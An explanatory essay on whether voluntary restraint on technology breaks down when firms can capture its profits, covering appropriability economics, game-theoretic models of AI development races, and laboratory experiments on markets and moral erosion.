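# Does voluntary restraint on a technology fail when private firms can capture its benefits?

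## The question and the terms it needs

Voluntary restraint on a technology is a choice not to develop, deploy or sell something that is legal and feasible, because of harm it might do to others. Scientists, companies and governments have practised it through pledges, professional norms and agreed pauses. Some of these restraints lasted for decades and others collapsed. One explanation is that restraint fails when a firm could keep the technology's benefits as profit, because sooner or later some firm will go ahead. On this account, restraint is easier to sustain when the benefits would go to the public at large, since no single actor has much reason to abandon it. The explanation matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because the companies that critics want to slow down expect to earn a great deal by going ahead.

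Rick Korzekwa (2023) wrote *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI. It draws on case studies by a colleague, Jeffrey Heninger, of geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa roughly estimated the value at stake at hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, yet societies held these technologies back or slowed them down. However, Korzekwa could not tell who would have captured this value. Much of the gain from more nuclear plants would have been better public health, which no single actor can easily turn into income. Pfizer and Moderna might have earned little extra from vaccines that arrived two months sooner, since demand was not changing that quickly. The temptation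 may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion, and Korzekwa called this "the biggest reason for doubt" that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

Whether anyone could capture a technology's benefits affects what counts as a case of restraint. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where an actor "might have expected to capture substantial value" but held off because of downsides that would have fallen on others (externalities). A society that forgoes a benefit nobody could have sold does not meet that definition. Korzekwa also expected AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. If restraint on those technologies was possible because their value was hard to capture, they are poor precedents for AI.

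### Why inventors rarely keep the full value

Appropriability is the degree to which whoever develops or deploys a technology can keep its benefits as profit. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave the classic account of why appropriability is nearly always incomplete. An invention is information, which is expensive to produce but cheap to copy, so a single buyer can reproduce it and destroy the seller's monopoly. Buyers also cannot judge what the information is worth until they have seen it, and at that point they no longer need to pay for it. Using the invention reveals at least part of the information, and employees take it with them when they change jobs.

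Patents let a discoverer collect only part of a discovery's value. Arrow gives the example of a metal found, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. To collect the full value, the discoverer would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance, any inventor prompted by the discovery to examine related metals, and everyone who benefits from that inventor's work, and no workable patent law covers all of them.

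Even perfect protection would not always give the inventor the whole gain from an invention. Arrow considered a competitive industry in which an invention lowers the cost of each unit from c to c′, and the inventor charges a royalty r per unit. The new price is c′ + r, which cannot rise above c because firms can always return to the old method. When the saving is modest, the inventor's best choice is r = c − c′, so the price stays at c and the inventor collects the entire benefit. When the saving is drastic, the inventor's most profitable royalty brings the price below c, so customers receive part of the benefit.

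Arrow worried that markets would produce too little invention, and his remedy was for government, or another body not guided by profit and loss, to pay for research. The same weak incentive to invent makes restraint easier, because a firm that would keep little of a technology's value loses little by forgoing it.

Some inventors nonetheless get rich. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, Teece traced an inventor's success or failure to how well the law protects the innovation, how hard it is to imitate, and who owns the complementary assets, meaning the factories, sales channels and support services that a new product needs. Teece called the first two together the appropriability regime. It is tight for the formula of Coca-Cola syrup and loose for the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method that anyone can use once they know it. The British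 firm EMI lacked sufficient protection for the CAT scanner, which its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield developed and which was perhaps the greatest advance in radiology since X-rays. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973, lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth.

Later entrants, however, earned the profits from scanners that EMI lost. How tempting a technology is therefore depends on whether at least one firm able to build or sell it could profit, and the inventor's own prospects may be a poor guide to that.

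Weak patents also don't imply weak profits. In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 research executives in 130 lines of business to rate, from 1 to 7, how well various methods protect the competitive advantage of a new product. Patents averaged 4.3 as a way to prevent copying, while lead time averaged 5.4 and sales and service efforts 5.6. Drugs were the main exception, with a score of 6.5 for patents, probably because it is easy to show that a rival's molecule is identical. Computers scored only 3.4. These ratings are opinions on a scale with no fixed anchor, and the sample left out firms without publicly traded shares, to which patents may matter more. But the general pattern, that firms in most industries make their money by being early and serving customers well, was robust.

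### How large the private share is

The private share is the fraction of a technology's total benefit that its developers keep. The rest goes to users, rivals and the public. The best-known estimate, from a 2004 working paper by the economist William Nordhaus, is about 2.2 percent for American business outside farming in the decades after the Second World War. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, explains the method.

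Nordhaus based the estimate on productivity, not on the accounts of individual inventions. When an innovation lets an industry produce more from the same inputs, either prices fall and customers gain, or profits rise. Nordhaus estimated that innovators capture 7 percent of the gain in the first year, and that this profit then shrinks by 20 percent a year as patents expire, competitors imitate and better products arrive.

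A simplified calculation shows how 7 percent becomes roughly 2 percent. If an innovation saves society one dollar a year forever, and future dollars lose value at a yearly rate r, the saving is worth 1/r today. The innovator's income starts at 7 cents a year and fades at a rate of 20 percent a year, so it is worth about 0.07/(r + 0.20) today. The innovator's share of the total is therefore 0.07r/(r + 0.20), which is 2.2 percent if r is 9 percent and 1.4 percent if r is 5 percent. Most of the drop from 7 percent occurs because the innovator's profit fades while the public's gain continues.

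The 2 percent does not measure how strongly firms are tempted, partly because Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on investment and risk. A company that invests a billion dollars in a new product and earns an ordinary return has captured nothing by this measure, though its managers may be very glad they went ahead. *Innovation*, a survey of the economics of the field by Bryan and Williams (2021), cites work by Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen which found that the social returns to research are at least twice the private returns. That gap is large, but much smaller than fifty to one. The two results do not flatly contradict each other, since Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen compare rates of return on research spending, while Nordhaus compares above-normal profits with every benefit that ever follows.

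The figure is also an average over a whole economy. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, also made estimates for major industries and again concluded that producers kept only a minuscule fraction of the gains, but individual technologies can differ greatly from these averages. The NBER summary contrasts weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and nobody can own it, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents may let producers keep a large part of the gain. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy*, argued that the pioneers of general-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity typically capture only a tiny fraction of the value, and thought AI might one day become such a technology.

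Even in pharmaceuticals, innovators may keep only a small share of the value they create. Philipson and Jena (2005), in *Who Benefits from New Medical Technologies?*, estimated that the innovators behind the HIV/AIDS drugs introduced from the late 1980s onwards kept just 5 percent of the social value. A related paper, *Surplus Appropriation from R&D and Health Care Technology Assessment Procedures*, gives the amounts as roughly $1.33 trillion for consumers and $63 billion for producers. That $63 billion is still a strong incentive. A small share of an enormous benefit can be worth more than all of a modest one, so a fair comparison between two technologies should either use cases with similar total benefits or compare the sums of money directly.

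### Forms of restraint, and when one has held

Restraints differ in the consequences of breaking them. The simplest is a pledge by one actor, who can drop it at will. A professional norm relies on conscience and reputation, so a researcher who breaks it risks losing the respect of colleagues. An industry code is a set of commitments that firms adopt together, with or without enforcement. A moratorium is an agreed halt to a kind of research or use, for a set time or until a condition is met. A law lets an authority refuse permission or punish violators. Pledges, norms and codes are norm-based brakes, and law is a regulatory brake. A moratorium can be either, depending on who declares it and what happens to those who ignore it.

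In practice, voluntary restraint is hard to separate from regulation. Legislation and costly safety rules did the most to limit nuclear power, and ethics boards enforce the limits on challenge trials, so neither is a pure case of voluntary restraint. Korzekwa thought norms were especially powerful in combination with enforceable regulation. A chief executive who even proposed building a reactor in defiance of the safety rules would put their reputation at serious risk, and it is hard to tell how much of executives' restraint comes from fear of the regulator and how much from fear of everyone else's disapproval.

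Whether a restraint has held depends partly on how long it lasted, how many of the actors able to break it complied, and whether there was a real opportunity to profit from breaking it throughout. A ten-year pause on a product that no one could have sold doesn't show that restraint held, because no one would have sold it without the pause either.

Restraint can also destroy the opportunity that firms are supposed to forgo. Technologies normally get cheaper as producers build more of them. Korzekwa argues that regulation and public opposition interrupted this process for nuclear power from about 1970, and costs rose because producers learned less from building fewer plants. Someone who finds little profit in the industry decades later may conclude that restraint was easy because there was no money at stake, even though restraint helped reduce the profits.

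### The hypothesis and its rivals

The appropriability hypothesis is the claim that, other things equal, voluntary restraint is less likely to hold the larger the private share at stake. Because the claim is about likelihood, one broken pledge, or one norm that survives a profitable opportunity, is not enough to settle it. The hypothesis predicts that, among technologies of similar total value and danger, restraint will fail sooner, or among more actors, where developers can keep more of the benefit. It also predicts that restraint on a given technology will weaken after a new patent right, a new market or a fall in costs raises what a developer could keep.

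The hypothesis is false, or at least not worth much, if restraints on highly profitable technologies turn out to last as long and bind as widely as restraints on unprofitable ones, or if they fail at moments that have nothing to do with profit. "Other things equal" carries a lot of weight here, because other things seldom are. At least six other explanations could produce the same pattern:

- Visible harm. People resist technologies whose victims they can picture. Opponents of nuclear power and of challenge trials still cite the Fukushima disaster and the Tuskegee syphilis study, though Korzekwa was unsure how far such events cause opposition and how far they just supply it with arguments.
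- Moral taboo. Korzekwa compares an oil executive who pays to spray particles into the upper atmosphere, and so protects the business, to a Bond villain. The executive might profit handsomely and still not dare.
- The number of actors. A handful of firms or laboratories can keep an eye on one another in a way that hundreds cannot. High profits attract newcomers, so this factor often moves together with the private share.
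- Ease of detection. A nuclear plant under construction is hard to hide, while a data centre that trains an AI model may look much like one that updates a search engine.
- Fear of law. A firm may hold back because it expects a ban, a lawsuit or a hostile regulator if it goes ahead, and describe the decision as a matter of principle.
- Weak demand. If few people want the product yet, abstaining costs nothing. Korzekwa was not surprised that nobody had deployed geoengineering at scale, given that it acts within months or years and the costs of warming are not yet very high. This is the hardest rival to separate from the hypothesis, since weak demand also means low profit. The difference is that weak demand makes the total benefit small, whatever share of it a developer could keep.

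Governments, like firms, can be tempted to develop a technology. They spend money on public health, cheap energy and economic growth even when no company can charge for them; Korzekwa mentions subsidies for solar panels and research on obesity. They can also want military advantage. Korzekwa's best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical is the Soviet Union's research on biological weapons, which didn't require a private market.

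A technology can tempt governments even when private firms would capture little of its benefit. Korzekwa estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. A country that received 1 percent of the lowest benefit estimate would get $10 billion, enough to cover the highest cost estimate. If governments in that position have still held off, the lack of private profit cannot be the whole reason.

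## What economic models predict

A firm that is thinking about breaking a norm can compare what it would earn with what it would lose. Call the technology's total benefit B, the firm's private share s, the penalty for breaking the norm P, and the part of the harm that would fall on the firm itself L. A firm that cares only about money abstains if

sB < P + L

P is the monetary cost that a norm of restraint can impose on a firm through customers who leave, employees who resign and investors who sell. The rule leaves out the harm to everyone else because the firm doesn't pay for it.

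In its simplest form, the appropriability hypothesis is that a firm abstains when its share of a technology's benefits is small and goes ahead when its share is large. Suppose that B is $100 billion, P is $5 billion and the harm falls entirely on outsiders, so that L is zero. With a private share of 2 percent, close to Nordhaus's average for American business, the firm would earn $2 billion and lose $5 billion, so it abstains. It goes ahead once its share exceeds 5 percent. With a share of 30 percent it would earn $30 billion, so deterring it would take a penalty more than six times as large, and there is no obvious reason for public disapproval to grow in step with profits.

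The rule is crude. It assumes that managers know all four numbers, and it ignores what other firms do.

### What rivals change

If another firm will deploy the technology anyway, a firm that abstains gives up the profit without preventing the harm. It suffers the loss from that harm, L, whether or not it joins in, so L doesn't affect its decision. The penalty for joining in, P, may also shrink, since most people blame the fifth firm to break a norm less than the first. This is the logic of the replacement excuse ("if I do not do it, someone else will"). Laboratory experiments have tested how strongly this excuse influences people.

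If the firm has rivals but they are not certain to replace it, it abstains when sB < P + dL, where d is the probability that its own restraint prevents the harm. Suppose the profit is $30 billion and the penalty $5 billion, as before, but the firm's own expected loss is $50 billion. Without rivals, the firm abstains because $30 billion is less than $55 billion. With rivals, it abstains only if d is above one half. If each rival independently has a 90 percent probability of holding back, d is 0.90 with one rival, 0.53 with six and 0.48 with seven, so the firm abstains with six rivals but goes ahead with seven. A fuller model would also let rivals take some of the profit, which would reduce the firm's incentive to go ahead. But every rival can make the same calculation, so the 90 percent probability is unlikely to last.

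*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models where such reasoning leads when several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, wins. Its AI works with probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. In a disaster, everyone gets 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

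Take the case in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All the teams have the same safety level, and one of them considers lowering its own by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times e. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total, so it pays ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

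safety level = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that number is 1 or more. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the safety level is one half and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Neither team gains anything from this. Each wins half the races at any safety level they have in common, so both would be better off if both chose full safety.

With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. Halving the enmity eliminates the chance of disaster in a two-team race and lowers it to 60 percent with five teams. A larger μ also reduces the risk, because skill then matters more and cutting corners gives less of an advantage.

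In this model, e depends on how much of the benefit the winner keeps for itself. It is close to 0 if every team would benefit no matter which one succeeded, so that no team has a reason to hurry, and it moves towards 1 if only the winner can collect the prize. Every team fully shares in the harm from a disaster, so indifference to harm does not explain their recklessness.

Knowledge about capabilities increases the risk of disaster. With μ and e both at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 50 percent chance of disaster for two teams that know nothing about capabilities, and 67 percent if each team knows its own capability, whether or not it also knows the other's. When capabilities are public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead over the runner-up allows, and leads tend to be narrow. More teams usually mean more danger, but if each team knows only its own capability,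 and capability matters a great deal, extra teams can make the race safer. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

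### Pledges with penalties

If every team would gain from mutual restraint, they might simply promise it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines when such promises hold. In its game, two teams develop a technology over many rounds. Precautions cost money and slow a team down. In the main example, a team that skips them moves 1.5 times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a team that skipped the precautions may lose everything in a disaster. Teams choose their strategies by copying whoever is doing well, rather than by calculating the best option.

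Without any pledge, the outcome depends on the probability of disaster. At a speed advantage of 1.5, careful development becomes dominant when that probability is above about 78 percent. Below about 33 percent, teams cut corners, and doing so gives the two of them the highest combined payoff. Between these thresholds, both teams would do better with precautions, but the population drifts toward skipping them. The lower threshold accounts only for the teams' own payoffs, so a regulator who also cared about bystanders would set it lower.

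Han and colleagues then let the teams sign a safety agreement before they start, which binds only if both sign. If a team signs and cheats, either its partner or an outside institution can slow it down, though a partner that does so also loses some speed. Nobody punishes a team that refuses to sign. Refusing still doesn't make winning easy, because the teams that prosper take precautions only when the other team has also signed. At moderate risk within the middle range, teams that sign, comply and punish cheats come to dominate.

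The punishment has to be severe. In the favourable example, it cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a careful team, and slows the punisher by only 0.3. When punishing slows both teams equally, teams appear that sign the agreement and ignore it. Unlike the $5 billion penalty in the decision rule, this sanction takes away the cheat's chance of the prize, so the cheat loses more as the prize grows. Firms rarely have a lawful way to slow a competitor this much, and Han and colleagues look to legal contracts for compliance, which moves their solution some way from a norm-based brake towards a regulatory one. They studied only pairs of teams, where it is obvious who cheated.

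A promise can do some good without a sanction if each team does best by matching the other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a similar game with this property. Suppose a team that skips every precaution has an 80 percent chance of losing everything. Against a careful rival, a careful team can expect 59 points and a reckless one about 24. Against a reckless rival, a careful team can expect 5.4 points and a reckless one 13.6. Two careful teams will stay careful and two reckless ones will stay reckless, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. This holds when the risk is between about 52 and 92 percent. Below that range, only mutual recklessness is stable, so a promise without a sanction does no good.

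### Why an owner might be more careful

A large private share can also favour restraint. Suppose the firm with the 30 percent share already owns a business worth $500 billion, and deploying the new technology carries a 10 percent risk of an accident that would destroy that business. The expected loss L is $50 billion. Going ahead would earn the firm $30 billion but lose it an expected $55 billion, including the penalty, so it abstains. It would abstain at any accident risk above 5 percent. A start-up with the same opportunity but a business worth $1 billion has an expected loss of only $0.1 billion, so it goes ahead.

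On this argument, a newcomer with little to lose is the main worry, because a company that expects to collect profits for decades has a strong reason to protect them. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so once a disaster is large enough to wipe it out, any further damage makes no difference to it. The company also has no reason to prevent harms that don't threaten its business, such as slow damage to people who are not its customers.

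Competition makes the owner less cautious, but how much less depends on the kind of accident. A firm has a reason to be careful, whatever its rivals do, if an accident would ruin only the firm that caused it. But its own care does little to protect it if an accident at any firm would ruin the whole industry, for instance because voters would respond with a ban.

Incumbents may also hold back because some of the profit from a new product would replace profit they already earn, which economists now call the replacement effect. Arrow showed in his 1962 paper on invention that a monopolist therefore gains less from an invention than a firm in a competitive industry would. Suppose an incumbent earns $8 billion a year from a product, and a new product that replaced it would earn $10 billion a year. The incumbent would gain $2 billion a year by introducing the new product, while a newcomer would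 gain the full $10 billion. If breaking a norm against the new product cost either firm $5 billion a year, the incumbent would respect the norm and the newcomer would break it.

The norm restrains an incumbent only if it feels secure. If a newcomer is about to launch the product and reduce the incumbent's profit to $1 billion a year, the incumbent can earn $10 billion a year by launching first. The norm no longer restrains it once it has that extra $9 billion a year to gain.

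Even a secure owner can move too fast when a technology is hard to withdraw. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a single firm that learns about a technology's dangers by scaling it up, which cannot be undone, and by waiting, which delays the gains. The firm may capture an outsized share of the gains if the technology turns out well, or bear too little of the damage if it turns out badly.

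Suppose a technology is equally likely to bring society a gain of $100 billion or a loss of $100 billion, and that waiting a year would reveal which but reduce any gain by a fifth. On average, deploying now is worth nothing to society, while waiting is worth $40 billion. A firm that would gain $30 billion in the good case and lose $5 billion in the bad one can expect $12.5 billion on average from deploying now and $12 billion from waiting, so it deploys now even without pressure from a rival.

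Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale the technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. They prove that such a cap gives the best worst-case guarantee for a regulator who doesn't know what the firm knows or exactly what it wants. The firm may go slower than the cap, and the regulator should welcome this, because news bad enough to slow an eager firm would have slowed society too. The speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon halfway. They assume that somebody can enforce the cap.

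### Capturable value and contested value

A developer who proceeds carefully and one who races recklessly may both expect to keep a large share of a technology's value, but only the second risks losing it to a rival. Value is contested if which developer gets it depends on who arrives first. A drug company with fifteen years left on a patent can capture the drug's value, which is no longer contested. It was contested while companies were racing to file the patent. Scientists who race to publish also compete to be first, but the credit they seek may bring no profit.

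Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built a model that separates the two. A few AI laboratories decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Faster progress raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every laboratory's business, and it also raises a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. The laboratories will accept another month of delay if it reduces the total hazard by enough. Under a common rule that moves all of them together, "enough" is simply the monthly discount rate r, the cost of receiving the same money a month later. For N laboratories that race, it is

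Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning and π is the contested prize's share of the industry's total value. The term Nr is larger than r because one laboratory's delay removes only 1/N of the hazard that a joint delay would remove. The other term is the contest. With three laboratories, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = one half, the racers demand a hazard reduction of 8.3 percent a month, 33 times what the common rule demands. The contest supplies 7.5 points of the 8.3.

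If N is 1, the contest disappears and the formula reduces to r. A sole owner would go exactly as slowly as the common rule, while keeping all the profit. Gan's scenario gives these results for three laboratories:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories race | 50% | 75% |
| They race, but each counts the full hazard of its own research | 3.1% | 33% |
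| Speed has no effect on who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| One common rule binds all | 0.06% | 6% |

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75 percent and the 50 percent in the top row are inputs, and Gan chose κ so that the model would reproduce the 50 percent. The contest explains 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, 39 percent if it is removed second, and 65 percent on average. That average falls to 44 percent if the danger at full speed is 25 percent.

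The amount of money at stake does not affect the laboratories' behavior in this model, because doubling every sum also doubles the value that a catastrophe would destroy. Their behavior depends on how much of the value they have to compete for. With π at one quarter and κ unchanged, racing laboratories devote 8.4 percent of their computing power to capability, down from 50 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 49 percent.

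The simple decision rule gave a different answer because its penalty P was a fixed sum, which a big enough profit will exceed. So the private share should matter most where restraint depends on disapproval and the harm falls on others, while the contest matters more where the harm would fall on the developers themselves. Since Gan counts only the laboratories' own losses, even the common rule may be too fast for everyone else.

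One laboratory's restraint achieves little in this scenario. If it cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the level the common rule would set, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk is still 57 percent. This reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve. In theory, publishing everything works far better. If every laboratory released all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. That agrees with the appropriability hypothesis, since complete publication removes the private advantage. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and their findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model omits.

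Laboratories in Gan's model choose one pace and keep to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and see each other do it. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, and the firms' top speed is 1. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

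The result depends on how dangerous racing is. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown. If it is above (1 − g)α, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and racing regardless of the rival is not. Between these thresholds, either racing or restraint can occur. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Steeper gains from a firm's own progress (a larger α) raise both thresholds and so favour racing, at least when the hazard above the safety line is constant.

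A larger β means that each firm's progress reduces the other's profit more, but it also makes a joint slowdown easier to sustain. Raising β to 1.5 lowers the threshold for a slowdown from 0.5 to 0.25. A firm that breaks the slowdown starts a race, and a race is worth less when each firm's progress reduces the other's profit. Fierce competition can therefore support restraint if both firms can see a breach and respond immediately.

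Secrecy undermines this restraint because a firm that can hide its progress for a while builds a lead before its rival reacts, and the rival cannot then catch up. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of danger, restraint survives such secrecy only if the delay before the rival reacts is short enough. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, studies firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. It derives the exact threshold that monitoring must exceed to rule out both firms racing until disaster is certain.

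This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases danger, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to what others do. The ability to respond seems a more realistic assumption for companies that develop products over years, though only if outsiders can observe what happens inside them.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

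Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, or to pause. Racing improves a state's odds of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of the system, in which case both states lose C. A state gains 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, so W is the part of the value that depends on which state wins.

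The formulas give two thresholds for C when two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win. Each state races even when the other pauses if C is below about 1.6, and pauses even when the other races if C is above about 8.9. Between these thresholds, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other to pause. A government that thought losing control would be five times as bad as winning would be good is in this range, so it would keep to a pause if it believed that its rival would too.

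The thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser still gets 30 percent of what the winner gets. Sharing the benefits so makes it easier for states to sustain a pause, much as a smaller contested prize does for laboratories. A large gap in capability can create a different problem, in which the leader pauses and the laggard sees a chance to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024. These show growing concern, but not what value any government would put on C. The model also treats each state as a single actor that moves once, although companies that expect to profit from the race can lobby their government to keep going.

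## Laboratory experiments on profit and harm to others

A firm that cares only about money ignores harm to outsiders. People usually give such harm some weight, and economists have measured how much by offering participants money to cause it. In the best-known experiment, Falk and Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013), participants in Bonn watched a video of mice suffocating in gas and then could earn money by letting a mouse die. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed, and the experimenters bought and looked after every mouse that a participant spared.

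In an experiment by Falk and Szech, 124 people chose alone between €10 and the life of a mouse, and 46 percent took the money. In a second group, pairs of one seller and one buyer bargained over ten rounds about how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of the 36 sellers, 72 percent accepted €10 or less in at least one round. In a third group, where nine sellers and seven buyers traded in a larger market, the share was 76 percent, according to the Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm*, and prices also fell over time. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

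Luetge and Rusch (2013) objected in *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets* that real markets operate under very different rules from the experiment, and that Falk and Szech had not identified any other institution that would do better. Falk and Szech replied that they had studied harm to third parties, not the merits of market economies as a whole. They suggested three reasons why trading might make harm easier: traders see what others are willing to do, buyer and seller share the guilt, and each can think that someone else would make the deal anyway.

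A more damaging problem is that people who decided alone did so once, while the traders had ten rounds and Falk and Szech counted each trader's lowest price. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) separated the effect of the market from that of repetition. Students in Zurich could split 20 Swiss francs with a partner, but if they did, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Some bargained over the split and others decided alone which splits to accept, either once or ten times. The table gives the share who accepted 10 francs or less at least once, with about 100 deciders in each cell.

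| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining in a market | 42% | 75% |

Repetition had a large effect, but the market had no detectable effect. This is partly because ten rounds give participants ten opportunities to lapse. They did not, on average, become more selfish over the rounds. Among those who decided alone ten times, 57 people changed their answers between rounds. Of these, 51 accepted 10 francs or less at least once, but only 24 did so every time. For restraint on a technology, repetition may matter more than the dispute about markets, because a firm that honours a moratorium has to turn down the profit every year, and a single lapse may be enough to end the moratorium.

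Ignorance of the norm does not explain these choices. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir asked 62 other students how most people would judge someone who took 20 francs at the expense of the donation, and 61 expected disapproval. Yet 62 percent of the participants who decided alone and only once were willing to give up the donation for 20 francs or less.

### Paying to avoid harm

A firm usually has a less harmful option that costs more. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) reports on a laboratory market in which sellers could make a product cheaply and harm third parties, or spend more and reduce the harm. In Switzerland, many buyers and sellers persistently avoided the harmful product, and the less harmful one sold at a higher price.

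Harmful production was significantly more common in China than in Switzerland, according to Bartling, Weber and Yao (2014), an earlier version of the paper. In both countries, consumers in the market showed less concern for outsiders than people who faced a comparable choice alone. This gap was smaller in Switzerland, where it averaged 14 percentage points and was statistically significant in some analyses but not others. The market weakened restraint somewhat but did not eliminate it. The difference between the two countries suggests that the strength of restraint depends a good deal on who is trading.

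Restraint also depends on whether the traders have talked. *Public Discourse and Socially Responsible Market Behavior* (Bartling, Valero and colleagues, 2022) reports three studies with 2,457 participants in 187 markets. Without discussion, the responsible product had about half of the market in Switzerland and a smaller share in China. An eight-minute online chat, held before participants knew who would be a buyer, seller or victim, raised that share by roughly 50 percentage points in both countries. Almost everyone in Switzerland then traded responsibly. In most earlier experiments on communication, everyone who talked gained from cooperating, whereas here the buyers and sellers earned less by trading responsibly.

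Discussion had much the same effect when people knew their roles and when the victims were absent from the chat. It also helped after several rounds of harmful trade. It failed only when participants could skip the chat or leave early. Most still took part, but participants saw less advocacy of responsible trading, and the responsible product did no better than with no discussion. Discussion seems to work partly by convincing people that others will behave responsibly too.

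This is encouraging for restraint based on social norms, but nobody can oblige a company to attend its industry's discussions. The University of Zurich's research summary, *Public Discourse Promotes Socially Responsible Behavior*, adds that the studies did not consider traders' differences in nationality and income, which may make lasting agreements harder to reach.

### When someone else would do it anyway

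Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested the replacement excuse by asking whether people are more willing to take a selfish action if another participant could take it instead. The 2017 version of the paper reported that participants did not use the excuse when a social norm classed the action as immoral, but without such a norm they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could replace them. The published version more cautiously describes the data as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

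A later experiment supports that caution. In the markets of Falk and Szech, each trader could make only one deal, so a refusal often reduced the harm. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020) removed this limit in *Morals in multi-unit markets*. Five buyers and five sellers traded over four periods, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one version each person could trade one unit per period, and in another each could trade three, in a market scaled up to match. In the third, any one trader could serve the whole market, so one person's refusal prevented nothing as long as others were willing to trade.

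Even when the gain was minuscule compared with the lost donation, 16 percent of people tried to trade when each could trade one unit, 32 percent when each could trade three, and 83 percent when anyone could serve the whole market. In that last version, the total amount of trade was statistically indistinguishable from what perfectly selfish traders would produce.

Ziegler and colleagues report that most participants still believed in the norm, with 841 of 1,022 considering it socially inappropriate to take €1 in place of a €1.50 donation. Participants judged trading a little less harshly than the same choice made alone, but about equally harshly in all three markets. Compliance nevertheless collapsed where refusing seemed pointless. This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 result, though the settings may explain the difference, since Ziegler's traders faced many small temptations in a row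 and could watch others give in.

A few unscrupulous people could also produce such a collapse by making all the trades. To test this, the experimenters formed markets only of people whose moral preferences were close to the median, and told them so. They traded just as selfishly. In another test, the experimenters showed traders selected results from earlier sessions. Traders who were led to expect more activity from others traded more themselves. This is good evidence that believing they are replaceable causes people's behaviour, and is not just an explanation they give afterwards.

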